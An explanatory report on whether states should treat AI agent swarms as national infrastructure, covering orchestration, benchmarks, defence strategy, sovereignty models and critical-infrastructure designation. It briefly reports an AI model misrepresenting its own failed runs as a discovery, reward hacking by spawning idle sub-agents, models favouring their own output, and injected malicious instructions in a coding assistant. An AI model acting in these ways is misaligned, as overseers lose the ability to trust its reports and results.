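# AI agent swarms as national infrastructure: how states might govern them, and whether early mastery brings a lasting advantage

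## What an agent swarm is, and what it means to call it national infrastructure

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, such as a web browser or a database, with limited human direction. An agent swarm is a team of many agents working in parallel on one goal, usually directed by a coordinating agent called the orchestrator. Swarms now carry out long tasks in software, research and administration. Some governments, companies and strategists argue that states should treat these systems as national infrastructure, much as they treat power grids, and that the first state to master them will gain a decisive advantage in defence, crisis management and economic planning. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what swarms can do and what "infrastructure" means.

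"Swarm" is ambiguous because official programmes also use it for drones. A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles that coordinate their movements, while an agent swarm is only software. An agent swarm might help plan a drone mission, but drones can fly in formation without a language model, so success with one kind of swarm is weak evidence of success with the other.

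*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models act as orchestrators, defines a swarm more narrowly. A single orchestrator plans the task, creates sub-agents with different roles and tools while the task is under way, and writes up the result. Several sub-agents can run at once. This definition excludes older automated workflows, in which engineers fix every step and every agent beforehand. Much of the research on teams of agents also covers fixed teams.

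### How a swarm does a task

Suppose a health ministry wants a report every morning on which medicines may run short. (The steps described here follow designs that developers have published.) An official gives the orchestrator the goal, the format of the report, and access to hospital stock records, customs data and manufacturers' notices. The orchestrator splits the work by groups of medicines, perhaps thirty, and creates a sub-agent for each group, with its own instructions and tools. Each sub-agent works in a loop: it queries a database, reads the results, picks the next query, and stops once it has estimated how many days of stock remain. The thirty loops run at the same time. Each sub-agent returns a short finding rather than the full record of its work. The orchestrator compares the findings, orders a second look where two of them conflict, and merges the rest into one report.

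An official then reads the report and decides what to do. Used this way, the swarm is decision support, meaning software that gathers information and proposes options while a person decides. If the ministry also lets the orchestrator place orders with suppliers, the same parts form a rather different system, which can act as well as advise.

Splitting the work saves time, and it also helps with the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. A single agent that reads stock records for every medicine in the country will exceed that limit, while thirty sub-agents each have their own working memory. But the orchestrator sees only what the sub-agents report. If the sub-agent for antibiotics mistakes packs for doses and reports a comfortable "60 days" of supply, the orchestrator can't detect the error from that figure alone.

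### Training an orchestrator

The simplest orchestrator is a general model with written instructions and a tool for starting sub-agents. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, went further and trained one. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and froze the sub-agents. Its reason was that a good final answer does not prove that every sub-agent did well, nor a bad one that they all failed, so it is hard to know which of them to reward. The reward had three parts:

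reward = λ₁ × (creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

Without the λ₁ term, the orchestrator tended to revert to using one agent for everything. But if λ₁ were the only added term, the orchestrator could earn reward by starting many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the λ₂ term rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced both weights to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

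Moonshot also began measuring effort in "critical steps", which count, for each stage of the work, the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start ten sub-agents, and nine of them need 10 steps while the tenth needs 40, the stage counts as 41 critical steps, although the agents take 131 steps in all. Splitting the long job into four equal parallel parts reduces the count to 11, whereas adding agents only to the short jobs would leave it at 41.

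The swarm beat the same model working alone on all three tests that Moonshot reported. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, the score rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts from many sources, it rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. On Moonshot's in-house test it rose from 41.6% to 58.3%, but Moonshot designed those tasks to reward parallel work. On BrowseComp, a single K2.5 agent that discarded old material when its memory filled up scored 74.9%. Most of the BrowseComp improvement therefore seems to come from better handling of memory, and one agent can get much of that without a swarm.

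Kimi, Moonshot's product site, lists a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls for the system. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, reports 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6. The survey treats those numbers as evidence of what Moonshot offers customers, not as a reproducible training result.

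### Where the gain stops

A hundred sub-agents and a speed-up of 4.5 times may look like a poor bargain. It is about what one should expect. Some of any job must happen in order: the ministry's orchestrator has to plan before anyone searches, and it cannot merge findings that have not arrived. If a share *s* of the work is sequential and *N* agents divide the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

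This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers have used since the 1960s. If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, 10 agents make the job about 5 times faster and 100 agents about 9 times faster. A thousand agents make it 9.9 times faster, and no number of agents can make it 10 times faster. A speed-up of 4.5 with 100 agents would mean that a little over a fifth of the work was sequential, although Moonshot's swarm may well have used fewer than 100 on that test. For a state that hopes to gain an edge by running more agents than its rivals, the sequential share of the work matters more than the number of agents.

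Errors also build up when steps depend on one another. If each of 20 steps is 99% reliable and any one failure spoils the result, the whole chain succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 100 steps the figure is 37%. To get 20 steps right 99% of the time, each would have to be about 99.95% reliable. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. A check that catches and corrects four errors in five raises the 20-step chain's success rate from 82% to about 96%, but a checker that is a copy of the model that made the mistake may well miss the same things.

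*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test of how these effects balance out. The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that never communicate, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debate with one another, and agents that have an orchestrator and also communicate with their peers. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, 260 combinations in all. Every set-up had the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget, so a team could not do better just by using more computing power. The table gives the results for teams under an orchestrator, the design closest to a swarm.

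| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with an orchestrated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | System administration and similar | 34.4% | −19.2% |
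| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

Only the finance tasks gained much from using a team. One agent could study regulation and news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator could combine what they found. On PlanCraft, teams did worse than a single agent. A single agent makes a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages. Teams whose agents never communicated did even worse, 70% below the single agent. Across all the benchmarks and team designs, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

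Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This threshold is a rough guide at best. On Terminal-Bench, which is below it, the orchestrated team still did worse than a single agent, while on Workbench, which is well above it, the debating agents gained 5.6%. The underlying statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on data not used to fit it, although it identifies the best design in 87% of those cases. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The paper's much larger figures for error growth, 17.2-fold in teams without communication and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator, estimate the extra work that coordination failures create.

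These results probably differ from Moonshot's largely because the two groups held different things fixed. Moonshot limited critical steps, which track elapsed time, and let the total amount of work grow, whereas Kim and colleagues limited the total. They also tested teams of no more than four agents, with models that are now a year or more old. A government would presumably buy a swarm to apply more computing power at once, which the study's design rules out. So it is good evidence that dividing work has a downside, but much weaker evidence about what a few hundred agents with a large computing budget can do.

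Newer work fills part of the gap. *SwarmResearch* (July 2026) tested an orchestrator that directs coding agents on 15 open-ended optimisation problems, at $50 per problem. It beat a rival multi-agent system on 10 of them and matched it on 2. Since the rival was also a team, this is evidence that good orchestration matters, but not that teams beat individuals. In a side experiment, the orchestrator could only choose which earlier solution to build on. The cheaper model that served as sub-agent struggled even with that, so the researchers gave the job to a stronger one. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) looked at teams of different sizes building web applications. Token use per agent (tokens are the units of text that models process and developers bill for) fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the effort. Token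 use measures cost rather than quality, and the figure of eight may not apply to tasks that need far less coordination, such as thirty separate medicine searches.

The extra cost need not stop a state from using a team of agents. In tests by Kim and colleagues, orchestrated teams used 285% more tokens than a single agent, or nearly four times as many. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on the market, costs $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). If one agent needed a million output tokens for the morning report, it would cost $40 a day and the team would cost about $154, both of which a health ministry could easily afford.

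### How good the work is

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, but the best model still falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

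The research group Epoch AI has been testing models on its own staff's work. An October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to employees, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models under test. In the November round, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Still, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is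 a problem for an orchestrator that has to check sub-agents built from the same model.

Both tests grade finished work and were not designed to compare swarms with single agents. In the October round, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. This suggests that they would be better at counting days of stock for the ministry than at deciding which of twelve looming shortages deserves the minister's attention.

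### What "infrastructure" means

People who call agent swarms national infrastructure may mean that others depend on them, that the law should put them in a special category, or that they are an instrument of state power. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

Dependence is a fact about how people use a system, and it comes in degrees. The shortage report is a convenience in its first month. It becomes infrastructure once hospitals place their orders by it and nobody remembers how to compile the figures by hand. Legal status has to be granted, and a legislature can do that before anyone depends on a system or long after. US law, for instance, reserves "critical infrastructure" for systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. For state power, the question is who can use the system against whom, or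 cut it off. If a country runs its ministries on a foreign company's agents, those agents are infrastructure for that country and potentially a source of leverage for the company's home government.

The history of earlier infrastructure gives some reason for caution about the last of these meanings. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, point out that early electricity grids were usually under state control and that the internet began as a US government project. Both grew into networks that no single state controls, and Singh and Sengupta think AI could do the same. The comparison is imperfect because electricity is the same wherever it is generated, whereas a model's answers depend on choices its developer made. There is therefore more reason to care who built a model than who supplied the electricity.

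"Sovereign AI" is the usual name for AI that a state can control without another state's permission. Singh and Sengupta divide it into four layers, and a state may hold some of them and not others:

- **Data.** The ministry's stock records may sit on servers inside the country and still be open to a foreign firm that manages them. Storing data locally is not the same as controlling it.
- **Compute**, the chips, servers and cloud services that run the agents. This is the hardest layer for most states, since US firms design most advanced AI chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them.
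- **Models.** Moonshot has published K2.5 as an open-weight model, one that anyone with the hardware can download and run. A ministry that did so would not need Moonshot's permission to keep using it, but would still depend on Moonshot for the next version.
- **Rules**, which Singh and Sengupta call norms: the languages, values and priorities that the system follows. For a swarm one might add the question of who can overrule it.

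Their formal model scores each layer from 0 to 1 and adds the scores, weighted by each country's priorities. Spending on any layer brings diminishing returns. Control over models also gets a bonus proportional to the data score times the compute score, so uneven investment earns a smaller bonus. A country with 0.8 on data and 0.2 on compute has a product of 0.16, while one with 0.5 on each has 0.25. The bonus is an assumption, but a plausible one, because training a model requires both data and compute. In practice, most states mix the layers. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is building a government around AI with Microsoft as a partner and a sovereign cloud underneath.

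People disagree about whether a lead in agent swarms lasts or rivals soon catch up, and whether swarms have improved defence, crisis management or economic planning outside benchmarks. They also disagree about whether a state should own, regulate or simply buy such systems, and whether officials can oversee several hundred agents that produce work faster than anyone can read it.

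## The case for early national mastery

The argument that a state should master agent swarms before its rivals is most developed in defence, and in the United States it is already policy. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US Department of War (2026) treats military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins". It tells its commanders to manage learning speed, cycle time and adoption rates as the decisive variables, and wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. Two of its seven flagship projects are about agents. Agent Network covers battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and Enterprise Agents covers office work.

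The strategy's central judgement is that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. The Department gives no estimate for either risk, and the balance could differ between tasks. If an agent that drafts purchasing documents misreads its instructions, someone can correct the draft the next day. An agent that helps to choose targets can make mistakes that nobody can undo, so the risk is worth taking only if delay would give the opponent a very large advantage. The Department applies the same judgement to both, and it lists testing and certification among the "blockers" it wants to remove. Scale AI, a company that also wants to move fast, calls testing a strategic imperative.

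"Speed wins" combines four arguments, about decision speed, copyable labour, compounding and lock-in. They have different premises, and one can accept any of them and reject the others.

### Deciding faster than an opponent can respond

Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) gives the fullest statement of the argument from speed. It compares the advantage to that of a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's. Scale sells agent systems to the Department of War, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

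Scale says that US planning for a whole theatre of war can take up to two years, and that even small changes can take months. It also says that staffs are meant to test their plans in simulations, but often drop this step first in a crisis because a run can take days and needs specialists. In Scale's design, a planner asks a question in ordinary language, and agents set up and run the simulators. Other agents read the results and start new runs with changed assumptions. The planner gets back a set of scenarios, and the commander chooses among the options. Scale is building a prototype, called Thunderforge, for the US commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, add that in a war with China the United States may not have even two days to plan.

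In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) expect an opponent with agents to outperform Western staffs that take 24 to 72 hours to make a decision. They think moving first will be "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare". Two of the three disclose that they are Scale AI executives.

For any of this to hold, deciding has to be the slow part. If a force takes *d* hours to decide and *e* hours to act, then cutting the decision time to nothing makes it

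(*d* + *e*) / *e*

times faster. A force that needs 48 hours for each can at most double its pace. To get three moves to one, it must have been spending at least twice as long on deciding as on acting. This is the same limit that Amdahl's law places on a swarm. The premise is plausible for cyber defence, where the action itself may take seconds, and much less so where ships have to cross an ocean.

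The faster decisions also have to be about as good as the slow ones. Scale warns that an opponent could manipulate an agent into producing plausible but wrong plans, which hurried officers might then approve. It sensibly recommends that the Department pit planning staffs with agents against staffs without them to find out what advantage the agents bring, which suggests that nobody knew in January 2026. Finally, the opponent must not have the same tools, because if both sides speed up equally, neither gets the extra moves. Scale reports that China is already developing a "command brain" for battle planning.

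Scale hopes that faster decisions will also deter attacks. This seems to be the weakest part of its argument. A rival can count aircraft carriers from space but can't easily observe how quickly a military staff plans. The state with the advantage would have to demonstrate it, and the rival would then learn what to copy.

### Expert labour that a state can copy

A country needs two decades or more to raise and train an engineer or an intelligence analyst, but once a developer has trained a model, running another copy takes only more compute. Scale therefore writes of "enlisting" millions of digital agents.

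Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the strongest version of the case for early mastery in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). What he calls powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and would work alone for days or weeks. The compute used to train it could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 10 times human speed, ten million copies would do as much thinking as a hundred million people. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei imagines a state with 100 million such "geniuses" that assigns ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. Presumably the state could also reassign them overnight to an epidemic or a banking crisis, which is the best reason to extend the argument beyond defence.

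The agents must actually be experts, though. The best model on the Remote Labor Index still falls short of professionals on most projects, and a state that copied it ten million times would also copy its failures. The work must also divide well among the agents, and most of the tasks that Kim and colleagues tested did not. Amodei himself notes that the response time of the physical world may hold the agents back, since even a million virtual chemists would have to wait for experiments to finish.

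The leader also needs something its rivals lack. If a rival can download a model that is nearly as good, the advantage depends on who has more compute, and running extra copies of the model adds little where the work has to happen in sequence.

### Agents that improve the next agents

Amodei wrote in January that AI already produced much of Anthropic's code, and that models might be able to build their successors autonomously in only one or two years. Whoever leads at that point may be able to widen the lead, a risk he calls "runaway advantage". Jensen and colleagues describe a military version, in which agents that outperform the best human researchers keep inventing new weapons and communications. They warn that once an adversary reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, nobody will catch up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how other states might react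 to an American lead, also cites compounding progress as a reason the United States might get powerful AI well before anyone else.

It matters what exactly compounds. Suppose that two states follow the same path and one is 12 months behind.

- If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always four times ahead.
- If agents speed up research until capability doubles every three months, the same 12 months are worth a factor of 16.
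- If progress then levels off, the follower reaches about the same level a year later and the gap closes.

The follower is 12 months behind in every case. Compounding changes how much a month's lead matters, but does not by itself lengthen the lead. To do that, the leader needs more compute or better researchers than the follower, or must use its temporary superiority to hold the follower back. Many advocates favor this last approach. Amodei, for example, would deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them during what he regards as the critical years.

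### Allies and markets that build on the leader's systems

Scale wants the United States to develop common agent tools first with its closest partners in AUKUS, its defence partnership with Australia and the United Kingdom, and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The shared tools, data formats and security rules would become a "reference stack" that other allies adopt instead of building their own. Scale argues that Europe's growing defence budgets will fund either incompatible national systems or a common one built around American designs. Once an ally has trained its officers on the system and organised its data around it, leaving becomes expensive.

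This would give the leader direct leverage over its partners but only indirect leverage over its rivals. That leverage also requires switching to stay costly, and the Department of War is trying to reduce its own switching costs. Its strategy requires modular, open systems so that it can replace components at commercial speed without the main contractor's help. Allies could insist on the same freedom to switch. Agents that write software may also make it cheaper to move data and programs between systems, which would weaken the technology's own lock-in.

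Scale partly concedes the point. It notes that Chinese language models perform nearly as well as American ones, even though Americans pioneered much of modern AI, and calls this a cautionary tale about the limits of first-mover advantage.

Amodei rejects one popular form of the argument, that selling American chips to China helps the United States win by spreading its technology. He compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He would rather have a coalition of democracies, not a single nation, master AI first. Its members would share chips and chip-making equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would stay because the coalition controls the supply, however easy it is to switch software.

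### Decisive strategic advantage, from Bostrom to Amodei

The idea that a lead in AI could settle the world's balance of power comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He argued that whether the first project to build a superintelligence gained this advantage would depend on how fast AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it. If this took days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started. If it took many years, several projects could advance side by side. At intermediate speeds, a front-runner with a lead of months could still suppress its competitors and establish a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

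Bostrom also considered whether the holder would use the advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not try to conquer the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts his view that an AI system may not share many of the restraints people have, such as reluctance to stake everything on an even chance of doubling it. Under national mastery, officials would hold the advantage and feel that reluctance, so a state that could dominate its rivals might well choose not to try.

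Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied Bostrom's question about projects to nations. He published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024 while, according to Lawfare, he was raising money for an investment fund based on its thesis. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he claims that a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks.

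The comparison relies on Aschenbrenner's expectation that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years is worth 20 to 30 years of technology. If AI only doubled the pace, the leader would need to be 10 to 15 years ahead for the same advantage. He thinks that a lead of months could be enough if AI improves itself very rapidly, and that the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them.

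Aschenbrenner's main condition is that American laboratories protect their secrets. Otherwise, he expects China to steal the algorithms or the models themselves and eliminate the lead. He also wants the lead for safety, because a country that is two years ahead, unlike one that is two months ahead, can stop for six months to make its systems safe. He would use part of the lead to work on alignment, whereas the Department of War's strategy accepts imperfect alignment in order to keep the lead. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reviews the essay's forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, which the strategic argument also depends on.

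Amodei makes a similar claim with more hedging. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But the claim depends on AI reaching something close to his "country of geniuses", and *The Adolescence of Technology* does not claim certainty or even likelihood. He says only that he is not sure nuclear deterrence would hold, because AI might find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He sees comparably powerful AI as the only real defence, so his argument depends on whether any rival has it.

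The definition of a decisive strategic advantage has grown more demanding over the years. *Demonstrating Restraint* defines it as securing one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustaining that position indefinitely. The coalition's victory over Iraq would not qualify. Nor would a planning staff that works three times faster, though that would be an ordinary and possibly valuable military advantage. Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and Amodei all write about AI far more capable than the agents now on sale, so the success or failure of today's swarms is weak evidence about their claims.

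### Clancy and Naugle's model of the competition

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) tries to map how states would compete for this kind of power. Clancy works at a University of Maryland security laboratory and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories. Their model is a causal loop diagram, in which arrows show how a change in one quantity affects others. They start with a cabinet of AI chips, combine cabinets into data centres, and add up the data centres to get a national total.

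In the basic loop, a country's growing use of AI leads to a shortage of chips. The country invests in more capacity, which arrives after a delay, and growth resumes until the next shortage. If nobody invests in time, the shortage stops the growth. Electricity, water, skilled workers and data each have a similar loop with a different delay, so a country with plenty of chips can still stall for lack of electricity to run them. Another loop connects rival states. When one gains AI power, the other feels threatened and invests more, which in turn threatens the first.

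A state can build up each input at home, recruit specialists abroad or use foreign models. Its rival can degrade the same input with missiles, cyberattacks, economic coercion or propaganda that feeds local opposition to data centres. Clancy and Naugle cite the Iranian drone strikes on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, which caused damage that contributed to regional outages. A state that concentrates its agents in a few enormous data centres is easier to attack because its enemies have only a few targets to hit, a risk that enthusiasts for early mastery seldom consider.

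They propose two measures, modelled on how analysts compare air forces:

- **National power** combines the compute available to run agents with three counts of frontier models: those in the newest generation, in the last three generations and in all generations. Foreign models count if the state can use them.
- **Sovereignty** is the domestic share of that compute and of those models, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

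The unit of compute is the zettaFLOPS, or 10²¹ calculations per second. By Clancy and Naugle's figures, one zettaFLOPS takes about 250,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip. If a state runs 4 zettaFLOPS and 1 of them is its own, its compute sovereignty is 0.25. If it rents another 4 abroad, its compute power doubles and its sovereignty falls to 0.125. A government can therefore gain compute power quickly by renting abroad, but it then controls a smaller share of the compute it uses.

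Clancy and Naugle assume that "agentic AI" covers all earlier kinds of AI, that it becomes an instrument of national power as it improves, and that states may use diplomatic, economic and military means to control who has access to it. They accept that all three assumptions are open to debate. Their model is qualitative. They fitted no data to it, its growth curves are hypotheses, and they leave numerical simulation to future work. The model cannot show that agents make a state powerful, because they assume this from the start. It is more useful as a checklist of what a state would have to secure.

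Clancy and Naugle expect S-shaped growth, fast at first and then slower as resources run out, which also fits poorly with the idea of a runaway lead. They suggest that those resources may not be enough for AI agents to direct a whole national economy autonomously. But they leave out improvements in training efficiency, which agents doing AI research might supply.

### Which premises are empirical

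Some of the case rests on values, such as the belief that democracies ought to lead, or a view of how much danger is acceptable in exchange for speed. These premises are empirical:

- **Deciding is the bottleneck.** Timed exercises could show how much of an operation goes on planning and how much on moving people and supplies.
- **Fast plans are good plans**, even when an opponent is trying to deceive the agents. Scale's proposed contest between staffs would test this directly.
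- **Copies add expert output.** The agents have to work with little correction, and the thousandth has to contribute something that the first hundred did not.
- **Agents speed up AI research**, and go on doing so before shortages of chips or electricity flatten the curve.
- **The lead is large and does not leak.** *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over rivals who have today's systems, but not over rivals who are only slightly behind. Theft, imitation and open-weight models all narrow the gap.
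- **Allies find it costly to leave** the leader's systems, even as agents get better at rewriting software.
- **Superintelligence can defeat a nuclear deterrent.** This is a claim about facts too, but nobody can test it safely, and for now it remains a forecast.

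## The dispute over legal status: critical infrastructure, public ownership or private enterprise

A state can depend on agent swarms without owning any of them. Private companies own the models that the Department of War is rushing to use, decide what customers may do with them, and can run out of money. People who agree that the technology matters to national power still disagree about its legal status. Some would list AI as critical infrastructure and leave it privately owned. Others want the state to own the companies, at least in part, or to build its own systems. A third group trusts competition between private companies, under laws that apply to every industry.

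### Do agent systems meet the test for critical infrastructure?

A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would be debilitating. The definition covers virtual as well as physical assets, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), so software can qualify. In August 2026, AI was not among the 16 sectors on the official list.

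Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US nonprofit known as ARI, wants the president to add it. The argument in ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, published that month, relies on a test from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure. CISA proposed four conditions for listing a sector:

1. Its assets, systems or networks provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
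2. Disrupting it would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing laws, policies and regulators do not adequately manage the risks across the sector.
4. It would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation offers.

ARI applies the test to the whole AI sector and concludes that the sector passes. It is less clear whether agent systems, a narrower case, also pass.

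On the first point, common function, ARI counts as part of the sector any organisation or facility whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI. This includes model developers, data centres, chip makers and the platforms that deliver models to customers. A swarm uses all of these but is hardly an asset in its own right. The health ministry's orchestrator, for example, creates thirty sub-agents in the morning, and they no longer exist by the time an official reads the report. The ministry is also outside the sector, because its primary purpose is health. The government could, however, list a platform that runs agents for thousands of customers. Agent systems could therefore qualify as part of an AI sector, but probably not as a sector of their own.

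On the second condition, much of ARI's evidence shows that people use AI often. In a 2024 survey, 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local employees used it at least several times a week. But an official who loses a drafting tool can still write letters without it. Some of ARI's other examples are not agents. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, and those older systems would presumably keep working if every frontier model went offline.

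The stronger evidence concerns failures that can affect many users at once. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because the code contained a syntax error.

Public services that share a model are much more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose that ten services each use a different model, and each model has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten services fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 1%. The average number of service failures is the same in both cases, one every ten days. No single hospital or tax office would notice a difference in reliability, but the country would, because it would lose all ten services at once.

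Shared agent platforms may therefore meet the second condition already, or may come to meet it. A government could test this by switching its agents off for a week in a planned exercise and recording which services stopped.

The third condition has kept other industries off the list. When the Biden administration renewed the list in 2024, it turned down space systems and the bioeconomy. Officials said space was already part of so many sectors that a separate listing made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. ARI replies that AI does have unique risks, such as poisoned training data and stolen models, and that no agency has matching authority over them.

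The first half of that reply is more convincing for agents than it looks, since an agent that reads a poisoned document may also act on it. The problem with the second half is that ARI describes AI as interwoven with public and private services, which is very close to the reason officials gave for rejecting space. Bank regulators already supervise banks that use agents, and health regulators supervise hospitals that do, but neither is well placed to deal with a company that supplies both if its faulty update disrupts banks and hospitals on the same morning.

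### What designation would change

The fourth condition depends on what a sector gets when it is designated critical infrastructure. Under ARI's proposal, a presidential memorandum would name a lead agency for AI, which would work with companies on security standards and identify the firms whose failure would do the most damage. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they could. AI would also enter the national risk plan that goes to the president every two years. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, adds that designated sectors get help responding to attacks, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often free.

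Designation as critical infrastructure brings few powers. The government's partnerships with designated sectors are voluntary, and a lead agency could not license a swarm, take one over or order a company to run one for the army. ARI says the sector would have to report serious cyber incidents under a 2022 law, but it separately asks Congress for enforceable security standards. It also wants the lead agency to coordinate use of the Defense Production Act, which already lets the government direct some private production without any designation.

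Mapping the sector's assets would be difficult. According to the Congressional Research Service, the national database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco listed its light rail system as one asset, while New York listed subway stations individually. Congress ordered improvements, and by May 2021 a shorter list had 1,404 assets, but even CISA said the results were of little use.

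Swarms would make the counting problem worse, because it is unclear whether a platform is one asset or each customer's orchestrator is a separate one. The Service describes a newer approach that protects functions and tries to make any single asset less critical. This suits agents much better than a list of assets would. For the medicine report, it would mean making sure hospitals can get stock figures some other way, perhaps from a second model or from staff who still know how to compile them.

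The main objection to designation is that it would add AI to a system the government has been dismantling. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the arrangements that had let companies and officials discuss infrastructure in confidence since 2006. Without such protection, a company is unlikely to reveal a serious flaw in its agents. A replacement was under consideration in early 2026. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson to expect agencies to fight over who leads. ARI's choice is CISA. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, explained that CISA already manages eight other sectors and is used to problems that cross between them.

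The White House seems to prefer a different approach, since by early November 2026 it was promoting an AI task force that did not include CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Designation would still be worthwhile if it restored a confidential channel and gave the government one office to call when a shared model fails, but it would do very little to settle who controls the agents.

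### Public ownership, in whole or in part

Ownership could settle that, depending on the size of the stake. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the US government should own half of the large AI companies. In June 2026, news organisations reported that senior Trump administration officials had held talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. Adam Thierer, who opposes all such plans, notes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the talks were preliminary.

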